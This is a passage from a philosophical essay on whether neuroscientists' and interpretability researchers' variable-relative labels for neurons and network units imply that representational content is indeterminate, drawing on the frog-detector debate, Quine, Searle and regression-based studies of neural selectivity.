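# Whether observer-relative labels for neurons and network features make their content indeterminate

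## Representations, what carries them and how they are labelled

Neuroscientists, computer scientists and philosophers of mind explain intelligent behaviour partly by internal representations, which are states inside an animal or a machine that stand for something, usually in the outside world. On this view, a rat gets through a maze because activity in its brain represents where it is, and an image classifier sorts photographs because units inside it represent colours and edges. In many cases, a researcher picks some quantities, such as the direction in which dots drift across a screen, measures how a neuron's activity changes with them, and says that the neuron represents the one it follows best. If the researcher had picked other quantities, the same neuron might have got a different label. Philosophers disagree about how much this matters. The neuron may represent something definite,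 with only its label depending on the researcher's choice, or there may be no fact about what it represents beyond the labels that people find useful.

### Vehicle and content

Philosophers distinguish a representation's vehicle, the physical state or structure that carries the content, from the content itself, which is what that state represents. Frances Egan, in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, ties content to a "satisfaction condition", the condition under which the state represents accurately. On a car's dashboard, the vehicle is the angle of the fuel needle, and the content might be that the tank is half full, which would be inaccurate if the tank were nearly empty.

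Egan's example is an adding machine. When the machine is in the physical states that stand for 2 and 3, those states cause it to enter the state that stands for 5. A full description needs two mappings, one that picks out which physical states count as symbols and another that assigns a number to each symbol. The physical states do all the causing, and the numbers come in only with the second mapping. The same goes for brains and artificial networks. An electrode picks up vehicles, and the researcher must infer their content by further argument.

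The third element is the label, the words a researcher uses to say what the state represents. The label for a fuel gauge is rarely in doubt because an engineer decided what the needle was for, but nobody decided this for a frog's nerve cells. Philosophers call content "original" if it does not derive from anyone else's thoughts or intentions. Such content is the main concern of the theories surveyed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*.

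### Why a representation must be able to go wrong

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses an example to show that a mistake requires a mismatch between a mental state's content and its target. Someone glimpses crumpled paper blowing down the street and sees it as a cat. The content of their mental state is *cat*, but its target on this occasion is the paper.

On the simplest theory of content, a state represents whatever causes it. If both cats and crumpled paper cause a state, it represents *cat or crumpled paper*, so its response to paper is not a mistake. The same holds for every apparent error, so the theory leaves no room for misrepresentation. A theory that does not exclude the wrong causes does not determine the right ones either, which is why Egan ties determinate content to the possibility of misrepresentation. A state misrepresents when it occurs and its accuracy condition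 fails, so it must have a definite accuracy condition to misrepresent.

Replacing causes with correlations does not help. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) discusses people who see faces in electrical outlets. It assumes, for the sake of argument, that an outlet sets off the same activity in the fusiform face area, a region of visual cortex, as a real face does, although the study it draws on did find differences. If correlation alone fixed the content, the activity would carry information about *face or outlet* and be correct both times. Saying that the brain got the outlet wrong requires a further assumption, such as that the region's task is to find other people. Correlation also allows several contents in cases that involve no error. Cells in the primary visual cortex that respond to a bright patch beside a dark one are called edge detectors, but as Baker and colleagues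 point out, such a cell's activity correlates equally well with an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects in the world, or a small piece of texture.

### The frog

The example philosophers return to most often comes from physiology. Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) reported in *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* that a frog will starve to death surrounded by food if the food doesn't move, and that any small moving object can fool the frog. They recorded from single fibres of the optic nerve while using magnets to move objects around the inside of a metal hemisphere in front of the frog's eye.

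Lettvin and colleagues sorted the fibres into four main groups. The group that struck them most, which they named net convexity detectors, responded when a small dark object moved into view and kept responding after it stopped. The straight edge of a large dark object had no effect, and neither did a colour photograph of flowers and grass waved about seven inches from the eye. A fly-sized object moving across the photograph produced an excellent response, but the same object fixed to the photograph and moved with it produced none. Their rule was to name each fibre after the quality in a stimulus that excited it most, but they admitted they were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers". So this kind of fibre had two names from the start, one taken from geometry and the other from the frog's diet.

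These fibres run only from the eye to the brain. Philosophers mostly argue about a state further in, which they suppose lies between seeing the prey and shooting out the tongue. In a pond, flies, frog food and small dark moving things tend to occur together, so the state correlates with all of them. Philosophers who try to derive content from evolutionary history disagree about what it represents. Ruth Millikan says it represents frog food, since snapping helped the frog's ancestors only when there was food where they snapped. Karen Neander says it represents something small, dark and moving, because the frog's visual system responds to how a thing looks and not to its nutritional value. David Papineau says it represents a flying insect, as Bergman (2021) reports in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*. Nicholas Agar combines the properties into small, dark,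 moving food.

The choice settles when the frog is in error:

| Content of the state | A fly passes | An edible beetle passes | A dark pellet passes | A brain-damaged frog snaps at a hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly | accurate | error | error | error |
| Frog food | accurate | accurate | error | error |
| Small dark moving thing | accurate | accurate | accurate | error |

All three contents meet the minimum requirement of allowing for mistakes. They differ on whether snapping at the beetle or the pellet is a mistake, and the frog's behaviour can't settle this because it snaps at both. Seeing the frog take a pellet shows that pellets trigger the state. The dispute is over whether the frog has then made a mistake or done just what its visual system evolved to do. Bergman observes that the parties also disagree about which verdicts a good theory should give.

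### How a unit gets its label

Lettvin and colleagues named the fibres by showing the frog many different things and asking what the effective ones had in common. They thought it hardly possible to measure a fibre's response against every variable needed to describe a moving pattern. Researchers today usually avoid this problem by choosing only a few task variables, which are quantities that the experiment varies or records. They measure a unit's activity over many trials and fit a regression, an equation that predicts the activity from a weighted sum of the variables. In the simplest version, they name the unit after the variable that explains most of the variation in its activity.

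A study of monkeys' glances shows the procedure clearly. Qi, Dal Monte and colleagues (2025), in *Compositionality of social gaze in the prefrontal-amygdala circuits*, recorded neurons in four brain regions of macaques while pairs of animals looked at each other, or at an object, as they pleased. For each neuron they fitted an equation of this form:

firing rate = b₀ + b₁ × (gaze target) + b₂ × (social state)

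The gaze target was either the partner's face or the object, and the social state was either high or low engagement. A neuron was labelled selective for gaze target if its activity varied reliably only with gaze target, and selective for social state if it varied reliably only with social state.

Qi and colleagues made several choices in arriving at those two variables. A monkey's social engagement cannot be observed directly, so they measured how often it looked at the face and the object in each 100-second stretch, and counted the stretch as "high" if the result was above that session's median. They also started with a third variable, the length of each look, but dropped it when none of the four regions reliably represented it at the population level. After that, the regression could not label any single neuron with duration.

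Researchers also decide how many variables a neuron can be said to encode. In *The Laminar Organization of a Decision Circuit in Orbitofrontal Cortex*, Livi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied mice choosing between two juices. They considered seven variables, including the value of each juice on offer, the value of the chosen juice and the side on which the mouse licked. Their earlier analysis assigned each neuron at most one variable. Their later analysis used LASSO, a form of regression that penalises the total size of the weights and so pushes the weights of unhelpful variables to zero. They counted every variable with a non-zero weight as encoded, and by this criterion about half the neurons encoded two or more.

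Researchers compare neural activity with only a few variables even when their recordings are very large. Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues (2025), in *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*, recorded 621,733 units in 139 mice and examined how their signals related to four key variables: the visual stimulus, the mouse's choice, the feedback it got, and the movement of a wheel it turned. Some neurons match none of the variables chosen. Leite, Adeli and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating theories of neural information integration during visual search*, sorted 113 neurons from a region that controls eye movements, using three variables and a measure of information instead of a regression. They judged 25 of the neurons to be specialised for a single variable and could not categorise 58. Those 58 did not fit a scheme built on three variables, with thresholds the researchers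 had tuned by hand, but they may still represent something.

### Pure and mixed selectivity

A unit is selective for a variable if its activity changes systematically with that variable. Its selectivity is pure if this holds for only one variable on the list, and mixed if it holds for several. *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* reports both kinds in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that judged whether two numbers were the same or different. Some neurons were selective only for the number, some only for the decision, and others for combinations of the two.

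Mixed selectivity can be linear or nonlinear. Suppose one of the gaze neurons fires 5 times a second when the monkey looks at the object and its engagement is low. Looking at the face instead adds 4, and high engagement adds 3. If the neuron fires 12 times a second when the monkey looks at the face and its engagement is high, the effects add up and the selectivity is linear. If it fires 20 times, or falls silent, the effect of one variable depends on the other, and the selectivity is nonlinear. Qi and colleagues tested for nonlinear selectivity by adding a term for the combination of the two variables to the equation. *Using fMRI to examine nonlinear mixed selectivity tuning to task and category* illustrates it with an extreme case, a cell that responds to the conjunction of "female", "actress" and "blonde-haired" but to none of these alone. Some authors keep the term "mixed selectivity"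 for the nonlinear kind. According to *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*, Rigotti and colleagues coined the term in 2013 to describe prefrontal neurons in a complex task.

The label "pure" always needs a list of the variables it covers. A neuron that follows number and ignores decision is pure with respect to those two, but it might also follow a third variable that nobody measured.

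### Features and polysemantic units

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to explain trained networks by finding the mechanisms inside them, usually treat "features" as the basic parts of a network. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, complain that researchers use this word both for something inside the model, such as a neuron, and for something in the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. The first is the vehicle and the second is the content, and the word causes less confusion if it is used only for the vehicle.

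Early work on image classifiers suggested that a single neuron might be the feature for red, or for a vertical edge. This idea came into doubt as networks grew. Some units are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. For example, a unit might become active both for cats' faces and for the fronts of cars. Many researchers now suspect that a feature is often a direction in the network's activity, meaning a pattern of activity across many neurons. Because a network can hold many such directions at nearly right angles, any one neuron may take part in several features. Researchers call this arrangement superposition.

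A polysemantic unit is much like a neuron with mixed selectivity, but the two terms have different criteria. A neuron has mixed selectivity if it responds to more than one variable on a researcher's list. *A geometric framework for understanding dynamic information integration in context-dependent computation* describes a trained network in which about 21.6 per cent of the units responded both to the rule of the task and to the stimuli, for example to the cue that made colour relevant and to the colours themselves. The rule and the stimuli are different kinds of variable, but they are related. To call a unit polysemantic, someone has to judge that the things it responds to are unrelated, and that judgement can change. For example, cats' faces and the fronts of cars both have a pair of round shiny things side by side, so a researcher who had listed that shape as a variable might have concluded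 that a unit responding to both had one meaning.

The unit's activity would have been the same in either case. Since the researcher chose the list of variables, does the unit have any content that the list did not give it?

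## The argument from relative labels to indeterminate content

Someone who thinks that the unit has no content beyond what the researcher's list gave it could argue like this:

1. A state's label varies with the observer's choice of variables.
2. Nothing in the system or its surroundings makes one choice correct.
3. There is no more to a state's content than the label it merits.

Therefore no fact settles what the state represents.

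Indeterminacy means that someone who knew everything about a frog, its pond and its ancestors would still find nothing to decide between "fly" and "frog food". It is only one of five things that a shifting label might show, and the other four are much less drastic.

### Five things a shifting label might show

A passenger walks towards the front of a train at 1 metre per second while the train travels at 30. Her velocity is 1 metre per second relative to the carriage and 31 relative to the track. Because velocity is always relative to a frame of reference, we can't say how fast she is moving until we choose a frame. Once we do, there is exactly one right answer. Content would be relative in the same way if a state represented one thing relative to one set of variables and something else relative to another, with a definite answer each time.

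A dashboard dial illustrates most of the other possibilities. Suppose someone finds an old dial in a scrapyard and can't tell whether it once showed fuel or oil. The factory's drawings would settle the question, but if they burned long ago, the finder may never know. This is underdetermination, because the dial did show one or the other but the available evidence isn't enough to establish which.

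Suppose the dial has two scales behind one needle, one for litres of fuel and one for how many miles the car can still travel. Each position of the needle then has both contents, and on a steep road the litres reading may be right while the miles reading is wrong. This is plurality rather than relativity, because the needle has both contents outright and nobody has to pick a scale before asking whether it is accurate.

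Some contents are coarse-grained. A warning light that means "under six litres" doesn't distinguish five litres from two, but it is always clear when the light is wrong. If the light meant only "low", its content would be vague, because the light would be clearly right at one litre, clearly wrong at forty, and neither at some amounts in between. A label might shift because the content is coarse-grained or because it is vague. For instance, researchers might be choosing between "fly" and "beetle" for a state whose content never distinguished the two.

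Content is indeterminate when no fact decides between the candidates, and not only in borderline cases. The standard example comes from translation. Dials are poor examples because their makers' intentions usually settle what they show.

### Missing evidence and missing facts

The American philosopher W. V. Quine (1908–2000) held that the evidence can fail to settle the choice between scientific theories or between translations, but that the facts can also fail to settle it only for translations. A. W. Moore sets out the distinction in *The Underdetermination/Indeterminacy Distinction and the Analytic/Synthetic Distinction*. Two accounts of the same matter are incompatible if some sentence is true on one and false on the other. When two such accounts both fit all possible evidence, the choice between them is merely underdetermined if some fact still makes one true and the other false, and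 indeterminate if there is no such fact.

Two accounts of the universe might, for example, assign it different geometries and compensate with different claims about how bodies shrink and stretch as they move. No observation could decide between them, but Quine thought that they disagreed about what is going on in the world. He did not think the same of rival translations of an unknown language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine* gives his best-known case, a sentence that a linguist could translate as "There's a rabbit" or as "There are undetached rabbit parts". With suitable adjustments elsewhere, either translation fits everything the speakers say and do. Asking the speakers which they mean doesn't help, because the linguist has to translate the answer too.

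By Quine's criterion, two accounts differ over the facts only if some arrangement of the world's fundamental physical states is compatible with one and not the other. For the frog, the question is whether more than one content is still possible once every physical fact about the animal, its surroundings and its ancestry is fixed. If only one is, the philosophers' dispute is a case of underdetermination. A recording that fits two labels equally well can't show indeterminacy by itself, because it captures so few of these facts.

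Moore also corrects the common misreading that Quine denied there were any facts about what words denote. If a word denotes rabbits, then it is a fact that it does, since it would not have done so had the world been different in certain ways. But no fact settles whether it denotes rabbits or whatever a rival translation assigns to it. Similarly, many facts decide between fly and full moon as the content of the frog's state, though perhaps none decides between fly and frog food. So the claim that no fact settles what a state represents is always about particular rival contents, which are worth identifying.

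One can argue that the content of animals' thoughts is indeterminate without accepting Quine's view of language. Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, rejects that view but agrees with Daniel Dennett that where no evidence settles whether an animal believes one thing or another, we shouldn't suppose that one answer is right and we just can't know which. Bennett thinks that sentences can have more definite meanings than thoughts do, partly because their parts have separate meanings. If he is right, refuting Quine on translation would not show that the frog's thoughts have determinate content. But the evidence Bennett has in mind includes how the animal would behave in all sorts of possible surroundings, and an experiment with two or seven task variables falls far short of covering them.

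### Why a varying label proves nothing by itself

The first premise is true, but nothing about content follows from it. Two geologists may label the same rock "iron-bearing" and "siliceous" because one tested for iron and the other for silica, but the rock's composition is the same under either label.

John Searle (2006), in *Social Ontology*, calls a feature observer-independent if it exists independently of us, as mass and photosynthesis do, and observer-relative if it depends on us for its existence, as money does. His rough test is whether the feature could have existed if there had never been any conscious agents. A label could not, because without physiologists no fibre in a frog would have had the name "bug perceiver". But a fact is not the same thing as the statement of it, as Searle points out in *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995). People need language to state that there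 is snow near the top of Everest, but the snow doesn't depend on language. Not every description is a matter of convention, either. Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, remarks that we don't arbitrarily assign the word "pump" to hearts, because there is a fact of the matter about what hearts do.

So a label can be observer-relative even when what it describes is not. The label "selective for social state" depends on where Qi and colleagues drew the line between high and low engagement. Once they had drawn it, they had no control over whether a neuron fired more on one side, and the neuron would have fired the same way if nobody had been recording.

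Searle's distinction raises two more problems for the argument. First, being relative to a frame is different from being observer-relative. The moon would move relative to the earth even if nobody existed to choose a frame. Second, observer-relative features can be determinate. An object is a screwdriver only because people made it, use it or regard it as one, but Searle insists that it is still an ascertainable fact that the object is a screwdriver. So even if the content of a neuron's activity were observer-relative, and not just its label, it would not follow that the content is indeterminate.

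This doesn't make content observer-independent, though. The label "responds to small dark objects" describes a regularity that would exist without physiologists. The label "represents bugs" also implies that the state is wrong when there is no bug, and philosophers disagree about whether anything in nature supports that further claim.

### The premise that carries the weight

The argument gets most of its force from the second premise, which denies that there is any such support. That premise is hard to establish because it rules out support from the wiring, the causes of the state, the animal's ancestry and everything else the animal does.

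One way to defend it is to go through the candidates and show that each fails. Egan does something like this. She argues that theories based on causes, natural functions or structural similarity have so far failed to single out one content, and she turns to the theorist's explanatory interests instead. But a better theory could still succeed, as she acknowledges. We would expect these failures if content were indeterminate, but also if it were determinate and difficult to analyse.

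A defender could also use Searle's principled argument against functions. Many philosophers hold that the frog's state represents whatever it has the function of detecting. Searle replies that there are no functions in nature apart from conscious agents. It is a natural fact that the heart pumps blood and that this helps keep the animal alive. But when we call pumping the heart's *function*, we add our own value that survival is good. If we cared above all about glorifying God with thumping noises, we would say that the heart's function was to thump, and we would consider a noisier heart better.

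His opponents define function by history. On Larry Wright's analysis, pumping is the heart's function because hearts pump and that is why they are there. Ruth Millikan has a more complex version. Searle objects that by this standard the function of colds would be to spread cold germs, since colds would not exist if they didn't spread them. He also thinks that a purely causal definition can't explain why we call some hearts diseased or defective. He concedes that nobody could object to Millikan's definition if she offers it only as a new technical term, but a theory of content may need no more than that. A follower of Millikan can say that a state which occurs when a pellet passes has failed to do what kept earlier states of its kind in existence, and that error in a frog is nothing more than this. Searle would presumably answer that a cause has just not had its usual effect.

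Even if Searle is right that functions are relative to an observer's values, there still seem to be facts about them once those values are fixed, just as there are facts about velocity once a frame of reference is fixed. He says himself that once we accept survival and reproduction as values, we can discover what an organ's function is. This may not settle the frog's case, because catching flies and catching food have both helped keep frogs alive. But any indeterminacy that remains needs a separate argument, because it doesn't follow from the observer-relativity of functions.

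Bennett does not appeal to functions. He imagines an animal that snaps at flies and sometimes at fly-sized bits of bark that the wind blows past. If it also has other ways of catching flies, and passes up every other chance to eat bark, that is evidence that it is after flies and so was mistaken each time it took the bark. These are facts about the animal and its surroundings, and if Bennett is right about their significance, the second premise is false of this animal. Frogs provide less evidence of this kind, since an animal that starves among motionless food probably has few other ways of dealing with flies. The second premise may well be true of some states and false of others.

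### A missing premise

The third premise rules out a hidden fact about content behind the labels. It allows someone to move from "no label is the correct one" to "there is no fact about the content". Anyone who thinks that labels are attempts to report content, and that these attempts can fail, will reject this premise.

The third premise also leads to a regress if it applies to every state with content. A researcher's decision to test for motion direction itself has content. If that content were only a label given by a second observer, the second observer's labelling would need a third observer, and so on. Searle avoids such a regress by holding that people's attitudes are observer-independent. A bill is money because of what people think, but their thinking so doesn't depend on anyone else's view of them. A defender of the argument could likewise restrict the third premise to neurons and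 network units, but would then have to explain how researchers, whose thoughts depend on neurons, can have thoughts with definite contents.

Even with all three premises in place, the conclusion doesn't follow. Take the cell in the visual cortex that merits the label "edge in the image" on one choice of variables and "boundary between objects" on another. Nothing makes one choice correct. That could be because neither choice is correct, but it could equally be because both are. We might then conclude that the cell's activity represents an edge relative to one set of variables and a boundary relative to the other. Or we might conclude that it represents both. To get to indeterminacy, the argument needs something like this:

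4. A state has only one content, and has it outright, not relative to anything.

With this premise the two labels compete, and if no fact favours either, the content is indeterminate. Without it they may be compatible, just as a speed of 1 metre per second relative to the carriage is compatible with a speed of 31 relative to the track. The first three premises give no reason to accept the fourth, which is a substantial assumption to make about a single cell. It may seem natural because we tend to think of beliefs in this way. Someone who believes that it is raining seems to believe just that, whatever variables a psychologist has chosen.

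### The pellet test

A frog strikes at a dark plastic pellet drifting past it. Each of the five outcomes implies a different answer to whether the state that caused the strike is in error.

| What the shifting label shows | Is the state in error about the pellet? | If two researchers give opposite answers |
|---|---|---|
| Relativity | Perhaps yes relative to feeding and no relative to what the eye picks out; otherwise the question is incomplete | Both can be right once they say relative to what |
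| Underdetermination | Either yes or no, but the evidence doesn't show which | One of them is wrong |
| Plurality | Yes as to one content and no as to another, at the same time | Each is right about one content and has left the other out |
| Vagueness or coarse grain | A definite answer if the content is merely broad; none if the pellet is a borderline case | One of them is wrong, unless the pellet is a borderline case |
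| Indeterminacy | No fact either way, even when the question is complete | Neither is wrong |

The plastic pellet helps to separate vagueness from indeterminacy because it is clearly small and dark, and clearly not food. If the question still has no answer, that can't be because the pellet is a borderline case of being small, dark or food. Underdetermination and indeterminacy are harder to separate, because a researcher who faces either has no answer to give. They differ in how the researcher should treat a colleague who disagrees. Under underdetermination one of the two is mistaken, but under indeterminacy, as Moore observes, there is nothing for the colleague to be wrong about, and we have to say that the two mean different things by some of their words.

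Indeterminacy is also compatible with many errors. Someone who thinks that no fact decides among fly, frog food and small dark moving thing can still say that the brain-damaged frog was wrong to snap at a hand, since a hand is none of the three. If the state had no content at all, neither the strike at the pellet nor the snap at the hand would be an error. Bennett takes that view of a vending machine, because he thinks its behaviour is too simple to support talk of error. He is also willing to leave one part of an animal's behaviour undecided, provided there are grounds for attributing error elsewhere.

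The pellet test misses one kind of indeterminacy. Egan notes that a detector of undetached fly parts would feed the frog as well as a detector of flies. A plastic pellet is neither, so the strike is an error on both readings. Quine thought he could prove this kind of indeterminacy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his proof reassigns the objects that words refer to and adjusts the predicates to match, so that each sentence as a whole keeps its import. Such a reassignment can't produce the difference between "fly" and "small dark moving thing", because the strike is an error only on the first reading. These readings are more like two translations that give a whole sentence different imports. Quine believed that translation could be indeterminate in that way too, but he had no proof and later called it a conjecture.

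## How a neuron's label depends on the variables tested

The argument for indeterminacy starts from the premise that a state's label depends on which variables the observer chooses. An example with two invented neurons and four experimental conditions shows how this happens.

### Two invented neurons

An animal chooses between two options, each either good (+1) or bad (−1). Let x be the value of the left option and y the value of the right one. One neuron fires at 10 + 4x + 4y spikes per second, and another at 10 + 4xy.

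| x | y | Average of x and y | Same or different | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | same | 18 | 14 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | different | 10 | 6 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | different | 10 | 6 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | same | 2 | 14 |

A researcher regresses the first neuron's firing rate on x and y, finds a weight of 4 on each, and labels the neuron mixed. A colleague describes the same four conditions by the average value of the options, a = (x + y)/2, and half the difference between them, d = (x − y)/2. Since 4x + 4y = 8a, the neuron fires at 10 + 8a, which doesn't depend on d, so the colleague calls it pure and labels it "average value". Conversely, a neuron that fires at 10 + 4x is pure for the value of the left option in the researcher's variables, but since x = a + d, it fires at 10 + 4a + 4d in the colleague's variables and is mixed.

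The second neuron could get any of three labels. It averages 10 spikes per second whether the left option is good or bad, and whether the right option is good or bad. A regression on x and y alone gives both a weight of zero, so the researcher would set the neuron aside as unselective. If the regression also included the product xy, the researcher would call the neuron nonlinearly mixed. But xy is +1 when the options have the same value and −1 when they differ, so a researcher who had listed "same or different" as a variable would have called the neuron pure.

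The researchers in these examples could all have the same recordings, and the two who disagree about the first neuron predict the same rate in every condition. So the first premise is true of these neurons. The examples don't support the second premise, that nothing in the system or its surroundings makes one choice correct. They don't specify the neurons' inputs, targets or history, any of which might favour one list in a real neuron.

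A poor choice of conditions causes a different problem. If the two options always had the same value, only the top and bottom rows of the table would occur. The first neuron's rates of 18 and 2 would then fit 10 + 8x, 10 + 8y and 10 + 8a equally well. This is underdetermination, and testing one more condition would resolve it. For a good left option beside a bad right one, the three equations predict rates of 18, 2 and 10, respectively. *Survey of temporal coding of sensory information* describes a similar problem in real experiments, where it can be hard to determine which code the brain is using when animals only have to tell apart a small set of stimuli.

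### Ten variables in the visual cortex of rats

Researchers have traditionally labelled neurons in the primary visual cortex by properties of the stimulus, such as its orientation or direction of motion. Zhang and Zador (2023), in *Neurons in the primary visual cortex of freely moving rats*, tested a wider range of variables. Their rats watched flickering dots for half a second, then went to one of two ports to report whether the dots were denser at the top or the bottom, and received water for correct answers. Zhang and Zador used ten variables to predict the firing rates of 407 neurons from five rats in each of five stages of the trial. The variables were the stimulus, the choice, the reaction time, the time taken to move, whether the choice was correct, whether the rat was rewarded, and four facts about the previous trial.

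Some neurons got labels that a researcher testing only visual properties could not have given them. Even while the dots were on the screen, more neurons were better explained by facts about the previous trial, such as which port the rat had chosen, than by the current stimulus.

Zhang and Zador then measured how much of the explained variation depended on each variable. If one variable's share passed 0.8, they called the neuron specialised during that stage, and otherwise they called it mixed. In most stages, between 55 and 80 per cent of the neurons came out mixed. The two groups were closest in size in the stage when the rat made its choice, with almost as many neurons specialised for choice as mixed.

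The observer also chooses the cutoff. In a balanced design with two variables, like the invented one above, each variable's share is proportional to the square of its weight, so a variable's share exceeds 0.8 only if its weight is more than twice the other's. If a neuron fires at 10 + 5x + 2y, the share for x is 25/29, or about 0.86, so the neuron counts as specialised with a cutoff of 0.8 but mixed with a cutoff of 0.9.

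These are also shares of only the variation that the equation could explain. On average, it explained only 9 per cent of the variation in a neuron's activity while the rat watched the dots, 19 per cent during the choice and 25 per cent during the outcome. A neuron at the 9 per cent average could count as specialised for a variable that explained little more than 7 per cent of the variation in its activity. Zhang and Zador expect a model with more variables for body posture to do better, and adding those variables might change some neurons' labels from specialised to mixed.

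One of the ten variables is whether the choice was correct, meaning that it matched the stimulus. If stimulus and choice are each coded as +1 or −1, correctness is their product. A neuron that followed only correctness would count as specialised because correctness is on the list. If the list had contained only the stimulus and the choice, the same neuron would have been nonlinearly mixed, and an equation that only adds up the effects of the variables would not have captured its activity.

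The study's list and cutoff therefore both support the first premise. But the study doesn't show that every label is equally good, because one possible label, "direction of movement", failed a test. The rats reported their choices by moving, so a neuron labelled "choice" might just follow the direction of movement. To check this, Zhang and Zador compared the neurons' preferences during the movement from the centre port to a side port with their preferences during the movement back. These should have matched if the neurons simply followed direction, but the correlation was close to zero (r = 0.011).

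### What counts as one variable

A researcher also has to decide what counts as one variable. *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*, a review of studies of the posterior parietal cortex, points out that researchers do this inconsistently. They usually describe a neuron that follows position as selective for one variable, although position has an x and a y coordinate, but they describe a neuron that follows position and context as having mixed selectivity. Both neurons depend on more than one quantity, but researchers regard the two coordinates as similar in meaning, and position and context as different. Researchers make a similar judgement when they call a network unit polysemantic.

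Researchers also do the reverse and build one variable out of two. In *Value and choice as separable and stable representations in orbitofrontal cortex*, Kimmel, Elsayed and colleagues (2020) offered two monkeys between zero and eight drops of juice for keeping their gaze on a point for several seconds. The monkeys could refuse by looking away. The regression had three variables: the size of the offer, the choice to accept or reject it, and the expected reward, defined as offer size multiplied by choice. A unit that followed only expected reward would be pure on this list, but if expected reward were left out, it would be nonlinearly mixed, like the second invented neuron.

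Kimmel and colleagues found no sign that units specialised in any one of the three. They note that some studies of this part of the brain have found specialised neurons and others have found mixed ones. They also criticise the common practice of reporting the percentage of neurons that represent a given variable, because it implies that each neuron represents only one. The earlier analysis by Livi and colleagues allowed each neuron at most one variable, so it could not have found a mixed neuron.

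The parietal review also notes that studies of the parietal cortex have mostly concerned movement control in primates and navigation in rodents. Further experiments could show whether this split reflects a real difference between the animals or has biased the findings about what their neurons do.

No experiment would determine whether to count position as one variable or two. This supports the first premise well, since whether a neuron is labeled "pure" or "mixed" depends on how someone counts. But it only weakly supports the claim that content is indeterminate, because a state that represents where a hand is would be accurate in the same cases on either count.

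### Direction or force

Disagreements about the motor cortex are more serious because the rival labels name different things. Researchers have described neurons in the monkey motor cortex by features of the movement, such as direction and speed, and by features of the muscles' work, such as force. Apostolos Georgopoulos is associated with the first approach, and Emanuel Todorov defended a version of the second in 2000.

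Direction and force are easy to confuse because pushing the hand to the left takes a different pattern of muscle force from pushing it to the right. As long as the monkey makes the same reaches against the same load, a neuron that tracks one will tend to track the other. If a weight then pulls on the arm, the same movement requires different forces, and the two labels predict different firing rates. Experiments have not always shown clearly which label fits. According to the same review, researchers have found neurons tuned to both kinds of feature, and the correlations between a cell's activity and the movement can change over time. Many researchers now study how the activity of a whole population changes over time to generate a movement, and pay less attention to what each cell correlates with.

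The motor cortex example supports the first premise, since the same neuron may be labeled "leftward" in one laboratory and named for a muscle force in another. It would support the second premise only if the two labels remained equally good after researchers varied direction and force independently. The correlations may also be unstable because neither variable was the right one.

### The chosen-value signal

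A regression can include variables taken from brain activity as well as ones that describe the task. When Hunt, Behrens and colleagues (2015) did this in *Capturing the temporal evolution of choice across prefrontal cortex*, a widely used label lost some of its support.

Four macaques chose between two pictures, each of which stood for an amount of juice and the effort or delay required to get it. Hunt and colleagues recorded 836 neurons in three regions of the prefrontal cortex during the second after the pictures appeared. Their regression included the difference in value between the left and right pictures, the side the monkey chose, and the value of the picture it chose, called chosen value. In all three regions, the firing of some neurons varied with chosen value. Researchers often interpret chosen value as a signal of a decision's outcome, since it depends on which picture the monkey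 chose.

Hunt and colleagues suspected that the signal was partly a by-product of decision speed. Suppose a neuron's activity climbs from 5 to 25 spikes per second in every decision and then stays there. The climb takes 400 milliseconds if the chosen picture is worth a lot and 800 if it is worth little. After 300 milliseconds the neuron fires at 20 spikes per second in the first case and 12.5 in the second, so a researcher who measures it then will find that its activity varies with chosen value. A researcher who measures it at the start, or after 800 milliseconds, will find no difference.

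To test the idea, they needed to know how fast each decision unfolded, so they used the local field potential, an electrical signal that reflects the combined activity of many cells near an electrode. Principal components analysis, which finds the few patterns that capture most of the variation in a set of recordings, gave them one component for the size of the response and another for how early it peaked. They added both components, taken from a neighbouring electrode, to the regression. Chosen value then explained significantly less of the neurons' firing, but there was no such reduction for the value difference or the chosen side.

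Burnston, in *Contents, Vehicles, and Complex Data Analysis in Neuroscience*, describes this result as explaining away the effect of chosen value, a stronger conclusion than Hunt and colleagues draw. They say the components removed only some of the variance. Noise in the components may have hidden a larger effect, or some neurons may carry chosen value for use later in the task. Hunt and colleagues also allow that the components may reflect the inputs through which chosen value reaches the neurons.

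If that is so, a neuron could track chosen value by tracking the speed of the decision. Burnston considers this objection and replies that it would not save the view he opposes, which is that separate parts of the brain carry separate contents and pass them on like the steps of an algorithm. He still thinks that patterns across whole populations of neurons carry content, and he calls this position a limited realism about representation.

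The result supports the first premise, because testing a longer list of variables weakened a label that had looked secure on a shorter one. If anything, it counts against the second. Hunt and colleagues had reason to doubt one interpretation of the chosen-value signal because of the speed of the decision, which is a fact about the brain. They also simulated a network in which two groups of units, each favouring one option, inhibit each other. The network produced a similar chosen-value signal, which shrank markedly when they accounted for the network's own dynamics.

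The label also depends on when the neuron is measured. In one of the three regions, neurons that strongly followed the value difference 300 milliseconds after the pictures appeared tended to follow the chosen side at 700 milliseconds. A researcher could therefore label the same neuron "value" at the earlier time and "choice" at the later one. But the neuron's own activity changes between those times, and a state's content might change in the same way without ever being indeterminate.

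### Brette's argument against neural codes

Hunt and colleagues remark that this kind of encoding comes from "the viewpoint of the experimenter". *Letting the Brain Speak for itself* (2011) had already pointed out that the experimenter chooses the scale for the stimuli and the measure of the response.

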